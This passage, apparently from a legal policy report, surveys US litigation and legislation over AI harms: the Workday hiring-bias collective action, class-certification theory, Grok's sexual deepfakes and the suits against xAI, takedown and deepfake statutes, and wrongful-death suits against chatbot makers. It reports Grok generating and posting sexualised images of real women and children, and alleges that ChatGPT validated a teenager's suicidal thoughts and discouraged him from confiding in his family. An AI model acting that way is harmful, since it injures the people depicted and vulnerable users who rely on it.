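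Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, but the judge found it plausible that the tools took part in hiring decisions. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, supported Mobley at that stage. In April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory in civil rights enforcement, but Mobley's suit continued without them.

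In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin preliminarily certified a *collective action*, the group procedure for federal age discrimination claims. Unlike a class action, it includes only people who choose to join. This one is open to applicants aged 40 and over who have used Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations", according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's).

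Workday had objected that the group would contain millions of dissimilar workers and countless employers, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The company also argued that a tool's effects could differ between employers, for example if it learned from each employer's workforce. Lin found that Mobley had adequately alleged a unified policy of using an AI system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that applicants' differing qualifications did not matter at this stage because their shared injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms.

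The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that this was a low bar. Once both sides have gathered evidence, Workday can ask the judge to break up the collective, and she will then examine it more closely. Some employers can switch the AI features on or off, so Workday may be able to show that applicants did not all face the same system.

Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs. Under the notice plan, they needed to know only that they were over 40 when they applied through Workday. An administrator would then check whether the employers had used the AI features. Anyone who joined would have their name disclosed to those employers, which may have discouraged people still looking for work. Many others would never have suspected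 that software had rejected them. An opt-in case leaves out both groups, while the class action in *Bartz* included authors who had noticed nothing.

The case has since moved slowly. According to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Workday won little from a partial motion to dismiss in March 2026. In June, Lin kept the California claims in the case. Law360 reported that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

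Even if Mobley proves age discrimination, damages will be harder to calculate than in *Bartz*. The age law sets no minimum award like copyright's $750 per work, so the number of applicants does not directly determine how much Workday might owe. Lost wages depend on whether each person would have got the job, which brings back the individual differences that Lin could set aside when she certified the collective.

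### Scale against personalization

A 2026 article in the *Washington University Law Review* argues that AI makes group lawsuits easier in some ways and harder in others. When one system replaces many human decision-makers, the claims of those it affects become more alike. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of female employees because many local managers had made the disputed pay and promotion decisions, and nothing tied their reasons together. If Walmart had used one scoring program, experts could have tested it for bias once for the whole class. Mobley's case depends on the same reasoning, as do suits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to many landlords. The defendants there reply that each landlord could reject a recommendation, and Workday could make the same argument about employers.

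Personalized output can make a class harder to certify. If a brokerage replaces a standard leaflet with a chatbot, each customer gets different advice, and the chatbot may answer the same question differently on another day. A court deciding whether the firm deceived its customers might have to read every conversation. The article limits this argument to cases where AI replaces something more uniform, because human advisers also say different things to different people.

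Lawmakers can make claims more alike by holding the developer liable. Customers use a tool in many different ways, but the developer's choices about design and training affect all of them. In *Bartz*, for example, Anthropic downloaded the books before anyone used Claude, so no one had to compare the chatbot's answers with 482,460 books. Colorado's 2024 AI law also required developers to take reasonable care against discrimination, but only the state's attorney general could enforce it, so it did not help class suits.

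Developer liability may make a company pay for conduct it cannot control. The article compares steel beams with word processors. When a beam fails, people usually sue the manufacturer or the builder, but when someone types a fraudulent advertisement, nobody sues the maker of the word processor. Many AI tools fall between the two. If the law treats them all like beams, developers may withdraw useful products or charge honest customers for the risk created by dishonest ones. Employers might also check a hiring tool less carefully if only its maker could be sued.

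The article also proposes requiring less proof of causation. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant alleged that an AI-scored video interview was a lie detector test, which Massachusetts bans as a condition of employment. If the applicant is right, CVS is liable to everyone who took the test, whatever their score. Illinois's biometric law works the same way, and its history shows that companies can owe huge sums to people they barely harmed. In federal court, the rule on standing could also exclude many such people from a case, as it did in *TransUnion*.

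### Harms that only a group can prove

Some plaintiffs could prove that a group was harmed but not that they were harmed themselves. In one of the article's examples, a brokerage's chatbot favors products that earn the firm more. It recommends them to 5,000 customers, when a fair chatbot would have recommended them to 4,000. Plaintiffs can use statistics to show that the firm steered about 1,000 people wrongly, but nobody can tell which ones, because a fair chatbot's answers would also have varied.

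The article suggests calculating the damages for 1,000 people and dividing the total equally among all 5,000 customers. If being steered cost each of the 1,000 people $500, the firm would pay $500,000 and every customer would get $100. The firm would then pay for all the harm it caused, as deterrence requires. But the 1,000 victims would recover a fifth of their losses, and 4,000 people who lost nothing would also be paid. Courts have been reluctant to divide damages this way in toxic chemical cases, which raise a similar problem, so legislatures would probably have to authorise it.

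In another example, thousands of little-known authors sue an AI company for the profit it made by training on their books. Removing all the books would ruin the model, but removing any one would not change it, so no author can trace any of the profit to their own book. Class actions normally combine claims that each member could bring alone, but no author here has such a claim. The *Bartz* authors avoided this problem because statutory damages do not depend on what a book contributed to Claude.

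### The class that Alsup refused

The article's account of similar claims does not explain why, in the same order, Alsup refused to certify a second class, for books from Books3. Anthropic had downloaded 196,640 books from this third pirate collection before it used LibGen. One co-founder downloaded them all, from one source and for the same reasons. Anthropic's conduct was as common to this class as to the LibGen class, and the defendant was again the developer.

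Alsup refused because it could be too hard to identify the titles and authors. More of the Books3 files were incomplete, and they came with less information about each book, according to the law firm Benesch. One of the excluded books belonged to a plaintiff who had helped to bring the case: Kirk Wallace Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* was in Books3 but not among the copies from the other two sites. (Alsup also refused a class for owners of printed books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, but he had already ruled that scanning lawful.)

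The article acknowledges that tracing an author's work in training data depends on the records a company keeps. The Books3 decision suggests that this condition deserves more weight, because the records alone led the same judge to treat nearly identical conduct differently. It also creates a bad incentive, since a developer that keeps poor records of what it copied becomes harder to sue. Moving liability to the developer does not solve that problem, but a legal duty to record the sources of training data might.

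*Mobley* could test the claim about personalization when Workday asks Lin to break up the collective, because she would then have to decide whether a tool that can behave differently for each employer still counts as one policy. The Books3 downloads do not test it, because they did not vary from one author to another.

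## Sexual deepfakes: suing the maker, the tool and the platform

A *sexual deepfake* is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual situation. Victims who find one know at once that someone has wronged them, and a single image can do enough harm to justify a lawsuit. But finding someone to sue is difficult. The person who made the image may be anonymous or 14 years old, the company that supplied the software may be overseas, and federal law protects platforms from most suits over what their users post.

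### The Grok images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public through an account on the social network X. xAI owns X and is now part of SpaceX. In December 2025 xAI let all users generate images through that account, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). People asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and the account posted the results.

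Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

The reporters estimated how many were sexual by running two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge the content, and then checking a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000. AI Forensics, a European research group, examined more than 20,000 for its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

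| Counted by | Period | Finding | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children | 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | None given |

CCDH's figure is higher partly because the group included men and children and counted anyone in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. All three groups sorted pictures by what they showed, which does not reveal whether the person shown had consented, and some users may have asked for pictures of themselves. The counts therefore don't give the number of victims, but the volume was still very high. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at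 its peak in 2023.

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies about 23,000 in all. About 29% of the 101 were still on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

These totals also leave out pictures that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. Grok was not the only source of such images on X, either. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem there goes much further, and that the company blocked research into it by AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group.

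X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, and the volume of images dropped. The following week it stopped the Grok account from showing real people in revealing clothing. By then several governments had opened investigations and some countries had moved to block Grok. A proposed class action reached a California federal court only on 23 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Fear of lawsuits may have influenced X, but government action and bad publicity came before the class action.

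### The person who made the image

Since October 2022 a federal law, 15 U.S.C. 6851, has let people sue anyone who discloses an intimate image of them without their consent. A plaintiff can recover actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees. Congress had real photographs and videos in mind, and it is unclear whether the law covers fakes.

The DEFIANCE Act would remove that doubt. It would let the person shown sue anyone who knowingly made a sexually explicit deepfake, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a guide to the positions of members of Congress. The defendant would have to have known that the person did not consent, or recklessly ignored the possibility. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have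 ten years to sue, starting when they discover the image or turn 18, whichever is later.

The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but the House has not voted on it. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). If the House does not act before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again.

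Most states also have laws against sexual deepfakes, though many allow only criminal prosecution. California lets victims sue, and since January 2026 its maximum statutory damages have been $50,000, or $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

A $150,000 claim is worth 300 times as much as a robocall claim, so small awards do not explain why so few victims sue. Federal court statistics have no separate category for these cases, so a reliable count is impossible, but few reach the news. In one that did, a New Jersey teenager sued a classmate in 2024, alleging that when she was 14 he had used an app to turn her Instagram photos into nude pictures.

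She at least knew who was responsible. When the maker is anonymous, the victim has to subpoena companies for a name, as the record labels did with file sharers. The labels spread the cost over thousands of nearly identical cases, but a deepfake victim bears the full cost of an investigation that may lead to a teenager with no money.

Suing can also expose the victim further, since court records are normally public. In July 2026 a judge rejected xAI's attempt to make women suing it reveal their names, finding their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The DEFIANCE Act would let courts protect plaintiffs with pseudonyms and sealed filings, but someone considering a lawsuit cannot be sure that a judge will grant these protections.

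Criminal prosecution spares victims the cost of suing, but prosecutors decide whether to bring a case. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a fake that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real picture. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. For an adult victim, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. If the defendant is convicted, the court must order restitution to the victim. The act does not criminalize making a fake of an adult and keeping it private.

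### Services that undress people in photographs

Some websites and apps exist mainly to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. *WIRED* reported in July 2025 that 85 of these "nudify" sites attracted about 18.5 million visitors a month and might together earn up to $36 million a year.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024 under a California law against unfair business practices. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of them had shut down or blocked users in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. Chiu could sue without a victim willing to appear in court, and a single case covered sites that served many users. But victims received nothing, and many sites were still operating when *WIRED* counted them a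 month later.

Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind an app called CrushAI in June 2025 to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which had been paid for the advertisements, said the company had repeatedly evaded its advertising checks. Few victims could afford to sue in Hong Kong, as Meta did. The suit could cut the app off from customers, but it did not seek compensation for the people in the pictures.

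In October 2025 the New Jersey teenager also sued the company behind ClothOff, the app she says her classmate used, and asked a court to shut it down and make it delete her images. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, which makes it harder to bring into an American court than the classmate was.

Minnesota has gone further and banned the technology. xAI challenged the ban as unconstitutional, with support from the US Justice Department. On 4 September 2026 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). xAI had waited three months before suing, which made the judge question how urgent the matter was, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026).

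Masnick (2026), the founder of Techdirt, thinks nudify apps deserve contempt but calls the Minnesota law "ridiculously overbroad". A ban on services that advertise undressing is easier to defend than one that also covers general image software, because the makers of general software would have to prevent every misuse or withdraw from the state. Grok falls between the two because it does many other things, but xAI promoted a "spicy mode".

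### The suits against xAI

xAI is an easier defendant to reach than ClothOff because it has American offices and enormous wealth behind it. Its defence so far has concerned where people can sue and whether they must give their names, as well as who should answer for the images.

Four people are suing in a proposed class action in San José. Three posted ordinary photographs on X in early January and soon found that Grok had publicly posted altered versions. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a child. Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue in a Texas district. xAI argued that the three X users accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. The plaintiffs replied that xAI had no screenshots of the sign-up pages, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him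 to later changes.

The judge declined on 28 September 2026 to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He has not yet decided whether it can proceed as a class action. xAI's decision to release the feature affected everyone in the same way, and the Grok account's posts could help identify the pictures, much as Anthropic's catalogs identified the books. But consent and the content of the images could vary from person to person.

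Other plaintiffs rely on different laws. Three Tennessee teenagers sued on 16 March under Masha's Law, which gives victims of child sexual exploitation a federal right to sue, according to AI Law Wiki's *Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026). A later proposed class action alleges that xAI used abusive images made by Grok to train Grok further. No damages had been reported in these suits by the end of November.

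xAI has gone to court itself, against both a user and a complainant. In July it sued a man awaiting trial on charges of sexually exploiting minors, alleging that he broke its terms by using Grok to generate abuse material. It was apparently the first time an AI company had sued a user over its own system's output, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. xAI is also suing Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, who had sued it in New York. It says she broke the terms of service by not suing in Texas, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Someone with less money might drop a complaint if it could lead to a second lawsuit in another state.

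Public enforcement has also moved slowly. In January, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI remove the images already produced and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*). Virginia and Oregon sued ten months later, on 23 November.

*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law. If Virginia proved 10,000 willful violations, xAI would owe $25 million. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says the company removed standard safeguards to attract users while telling consumers it was protecting them. xAI replies that sexual images of children and explicit images of real people without their consent have no place on X or in Grok, and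 that the authorities should prosecute the people who try to make them.

### Who created the picture

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a user uploads a fake picture to a forum, the victim usually cannot win damages from the forum for hosting it. But a company loses this protection for material it helped create or develop, even in part. With an AI image, the user provides the photograph and the request, and the company's model produces the picture. According to *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026), it was still undecided in January 2026 whether the model's owner counts as the creator or only the host.

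Two rulings about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook give the best indication so far. A federal judge in California issued both on 24 March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had produced text and images for the scammers' advertisements. The judge held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from that claim, because the new material was Meta's own creation even if the scammers had inspired it. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge dismissed the case because the scammers alone had created the content.

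*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that, on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 immunity does not cover anything new that a model produces. On that reading, xAI would have little protection for pictures Grok made, and even less on X, where Grok's own account posted them. A higher court could disagree, and xAI can argue that a person who requests a particular picture is its real author. If the user later posts the picture on another site, that site can still rely on Section 230.

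Losing the immunity does not make a company liable. The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost in June because federal securities law barred their state claims. A deepfake plaintiff would still need a law that covers what xAI did, and liability under most of those laws depends on what the defendant knew. Under the DEFIANCE Act, xAI could argue that software has no knowledge of consent. Meta made a similar argument about its automated checks on advertisements, and the judge called it "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software. Goldman thinks the question of when a company knows what its machines have processed deserved more careful treatment.

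The DEFIANCE Act could also produce the kind of liability that worried judges in the White Castle case. If 1% of the 1.8 million images in the *Times* estimate qualified, damages at $150,000 each would total $2.7 billion. Large damages seem less excessive for a fake sexual image than for a fingerprint scan at work, but a court would still have to decide whether an amount set with one vindictive person in mind is appropriate for a company that made thousands of images.

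### The 48-hour removal rule

The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images on request and leaves enforcement to the FTC. It does not give victims a right to sue, although some summaries say it does.

A victim, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request with enough information to find the image, a brief statement of good-faith belief that it is not consensual, and contact details. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The rule applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry material from users, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. It does not apply to email or internet providers.

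Before the act, a victim's chance of getting an image removed depended heavily on how they reported it. In a 2024 audit, Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others in more than three weeks. X risked damages if it ignored a valid copyright notice, while its own nudity policy carried no such penalty. The sample was small and covered only one platform, but the results suggest that a legal duty to remove intimate images could make a large difference.

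Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The FTC then began enforcing the rule and sent warning letters to a dozen websites. Each violation can cost a platform more than $50,000, so ignoring many requests could be expensive. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026) describes a website where people can complain to the agency if their requests go unanswered. The agency has not published figures on how many requests platforms receive or how many they meet within 48 hours, so it is too early to say how well the rule works.

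The act would also not have covered many of the Grok images. It uses the 2022 law's definition of an intimate image, which requires nudity, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. A realistic picture that puts a stranger in a bikini can humiliate her without meeting that definition. The removal duty applies only to published images, so it does not cover pictures that someone generates in Grok's app but does not publish.

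### False notices and free speech

Before Congress passed the act, EFF and other digital rights groups warned that people would use it to remove lawful material. Platforms risk a penalty for leaving an image up but are protected if they remove a lawful one in good faith. The act has no counter-notice process like the one in copyright law and no specific penalty for a false request. Its criminal provisions exempt matters of public concern, but its removal rule does not. A person in a news photograph that shows nudity could therefore get it removed.

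President Trump gave critics of the bill an example of how it could be misused when he told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use it for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. He would need a picture that fits the act's definition, but a platform with thousands of requests and 48 hours to answer them may not check closely. Copyright takedown notices from individuals were often wrong, even though copyright law allows suits over knowingly false ones.

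Supporters of the Take It Down Act have a good argument against adding a copyright-style counter-notice, which puts disputed material back online unless the owner sues. Someone who posted a fake could get it restored by objecting, and the victim would have to sue to keep it down, although the act gives victims no right to sue. Copies could also spread in the meantime. The act's definition of an intimate image also limits abuse, since it does not cover a political post or a bad review.

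A penalty for knowingly false requests would not cause that problem, though it might deter some genuine victims who worry that a platform will not believe them. Letting people who post lawful pictures appeal to a human reviewer, with the image staying offline until the decision, would protect them with less risk to victims. The act requires neither such a penalty nor an appeal.

The DEFIANCE Act has support from groups that worry about online censorship. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* argues that the bill is specific enough to protect lawful speech. A suit against the person responsible gives a judge time to hear both sides before anyone pays, but it does little to help a victim who needs the image taken down within days.

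### Australia's eSafety Commissioner

In Australia, one regulator both gets images removed and pursues the people who post them. A victim can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, whose staff contact the platform or order it to remove the image, normally within 24 hours. The commissioner's office received 7,270 reports of image-based abuse in the year to June 2024, many of them about sexual extortion rather than deepfakes. It says it succeeds in up to 98% of cases where it seeks removal. The office judges its own success, and the figure excludes victims who never complain and copies that nobody reports.

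The commissioner can also take individuals to court without the victims having to sue. Anthony Rotondo posted deepfakes of prominent Australian women on the Mr. Deepfakes site and told the commissioner that the removal notice meant nothing to him because he was not an Australian resident. He later travelled to Australia, where police arrested him. In September 2025 a federal court ordered him to pay A$343,500 to the state, not to the women.

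A company responded more quickly to the threat of a much larger penalty. The commissioner warned a British-based operator of nudify services that it could face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The services had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. In November 2025 the operator blocked Australian users, though the services remained available elsewhere.

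## Chatbot injuries and the dispute over rights to sue in new AI laws

Parents whose child dies after months of conversations with a chatbot face few of the obstacles that stop deepfake victims from suing. They know which company ran the chatbot, and that company has American offices, money, and records of what the chatbot told the child. The loss is large enough for a lawyer to take the case for a share of the recovery. Families have therefore sued individually under ordinary injury law, without statutory damages or a class action. State lawmakers are deciding whether new AI laws should give people further rights to sue, and they disagree mostly about injuries much less serious than a death.

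### Suits by families

Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to a character on its Character.AI app. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence and *strict product liability*, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. In May 2025 the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of the claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with the company and with Google, which they had also sued. The parties did not publish the terms, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

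Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Edelson PC (2026), their law firm, describes *Raine v. OpenAI* as the first wrongful death suit against the company. The Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model Adam used in ChatGPT, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

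The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If so, the threat of statutory damages for copyright infringement may be part of the reason. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

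California has since grouped *Raine* with similar suits from Los Angeles, San Diego and other counties. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that one San Francisco judge now handles pretrial matters for all of them. Unlike members of a class action, each family keeps its own claim and lawyer. The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The conversations differ from case to case, but the judge can decide questions about ChatGPT's design once for all of them.

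One of those questions is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service. If courts agree, the strict liability claims would fail and the families would have to prove negligence. The families argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because OpenAI's design put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. They can take some encouragement from a 2026 case in Los Angeles, where a jury returned a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube for negligently designing addictive services.

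Other suits come from plaintiffs who never used ChatGPT. A shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, after OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". Seven suits filed in April accuse the company of negligently failing to warn the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Further suits allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's advice to report the account; OpenAI disputes this (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI has admitted it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised. The plaintiffs still have to show that the company owed a duty to strangers and that a report would have prevented the attack.

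### State suits against chatbot companies

Kentucky sued Character Technologies under the state's consumer protection and privacy laws more than a year after Garcia sued the same company. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls Kentucky's suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state asked the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance and to bar OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot as safe or collecting children's data without parental consent. The state had also opened a criminal investigation, which private plaintiffs cannot do.

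On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits against OpenAI. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. Because the states filed separately, nine state courts, including Florida's, will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

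### Two California laws

California has written rights to sue into two laws on *companion chatbots*, which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The definition can include general assistants such as ChatGPT. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, requires every operator to have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, and to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit images.

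Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. Its longer list of duties covers crisis referrals, default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day, parental controls, and measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging self-harm. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text. The table compares who can enforce each law and what those enforcers can recover.

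| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Who can sue | Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent for the child |
| Damages | Actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual loss only |
| Minimum harm | None stated | More than $1,000 if financial, "serious emotional distress" if emotional |
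| Legal fees | Yes | Yes |
| Public penalties | None in the act | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. The deletion has no delayed start, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed this year. The replacement duties do not begin until 1 July. For those six months, California will apparently have no specific rule requiring a chatbot to remind a child to take a break, though general injury law and SB 243's suicide protocol will still apply.

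The rest of SB 243 remains in force, including its right to sue, and both laws state that their remedies add to those available under other laws. From July 2027, the family of a child who self-harmed could therefore sue under SB 243 if the operator had no suicide protocol, and under Adam's Law if it failed to provide the required crisis referral. Adam's Law removes the $1,000 minimum only for duties that apply specifically to minors.

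That change could matter a great deal for small, widespread violations. Suppose an operator negligently fails to send ten break reminders to each of 100,000 children. Under SB 243, it could owe $1 billion if every child showed an injury and courts counted each missed reminder separately, as Illinois once counted fingerprint scans. Under Adam's Law, only children who had suffered actual harm could sue, but public prosecutors could seek up to $500 million if courts counted one violation per child, or $5 billion if they counted each missed reminder. Penalties could therefore still multiply under Adam's Law, but prosecutors could seek less than the maximum, whereas SB 243 sets a minimum of $1,000 per violation.

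Private plaintiffs can't enforce every part of Adam's Law either. They can sue over crisis protocols, usage limits and harmful conversations, including those with prohibited advertising, but not over age checks, audits or the sale of children's data. California's unfair competition law normally lets people who have lost money sue over breaches of other statutes. Adam's Law blocks that option, leaving public prosecutors to enforce these duties.

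Under Adam's Law, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. Families need those records to prove their cases. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026, says his family had no information for three months while the police examined the boy's devices. A company that deletes the conversations would face a public penalty, but the family couldn't sue over the deletion under Adam's Law.

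### The argument over private rights to sue

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, Goldberg and Hansen oppose letting people sue under AI laws without an actual injury. Goldberg is a managing partner at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies. They argue that lawyers look for technical errors, multiply the number of errors by a fixed sum and collect a settlement from a company that cannot risk a trial. In California, lawyers sued car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "Annual Percentage Rate", until voters in 2004 limited such suits to people who had lost money or property.

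To show that settlements serve lawyers, they cite a study of Illinois biometric suits that found an average payout of $506 to each plaintiff and $11.5 million to the lawyers. This compares one person's payment with the fee for a whole case. If the lawyers took the usual third, the class received about $23 million. Their claim that private suits do nothing for the public is also too strong, since Facebook deleted its Illinois users' face data under a settlement. But they are right that the Illinois act produced huge claims over fingerprint scans that did little harm.

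Their argument about fault applies more directly to AI. When an AI system makes a mistake, the developer, the business using it or the customer may have caused it. A regulator can investigate before deciding whom to punish, and can let a company that acted in good faith fix the problem. California's attorney general reported in 2021 that 75% of the companies that received a notice under the state's privacy law then complied. Giving companies a chance to fix the problem works well for a missing disclosure, but a later correction would not have helped Adam Raine.

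Goldberg and Hansen also say that injured people do not need new rights, because ordinary law already lets them sue. The chatbot cases partly support this view, since neither Garcia nor the Raines needed an AI statute to sue. But if courts accept that ChatGPT is a service, families will lose their strict liability claims. Adam's Law would help future plaintiffs who are children because it applies to both products and services and sets out what an operator must do.

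On the other side, *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law* (Scholz, 2022) argues that private suits bring in money and information that agencies lack. *Discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, can reveal what a company knew, and even a losing suit may help regulators decide what to investigate. Scholz wants both kinds of enforcement, so that one continues when the other lacks money or political support. The order of events in the chatbot cases fits this account, though the states' August 2026 settlement with Meta over teenagers' use of social media may also have encouraged them.

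Scholz adds that privacy is a personal right, so people should be able to challenge a company's violations of their privacy themselves. Limiting suits to large companies puts the cost on firms that can bear it, but leaves the victims of small firms without a remedy.

Law professor Daniel Solove writes on his TeachPrivacy blog that agencies favour open-and-shut cases, which are not always the most harmful ones, and that their budgets rarely grow when they win. A victim who complains may never hear back. Solove takes the Los Angeles verdict and a $375 million verdict against Meta in New Mexico as evidence that private litigation is essential. But New Mexico's attorney general brought the New Mexico case, so it better supports Solove's other point, that enforcement works best with several enforcers.

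Supporters who insist on a private right to sue can also lose the whole law. In 2021 Florida's House voted 118 to 1 for a privacy bill with a right to sue. The Senate removed that right, the House refused the change, and the bill died. Goldberg and Hansen wrote that state AI bills with private rights of action had failed. A few months later, SB 243 passed with one. The California Senate approved the final version of Adam's Law by 39 votes to none.

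### Laws that only public officials can enforce

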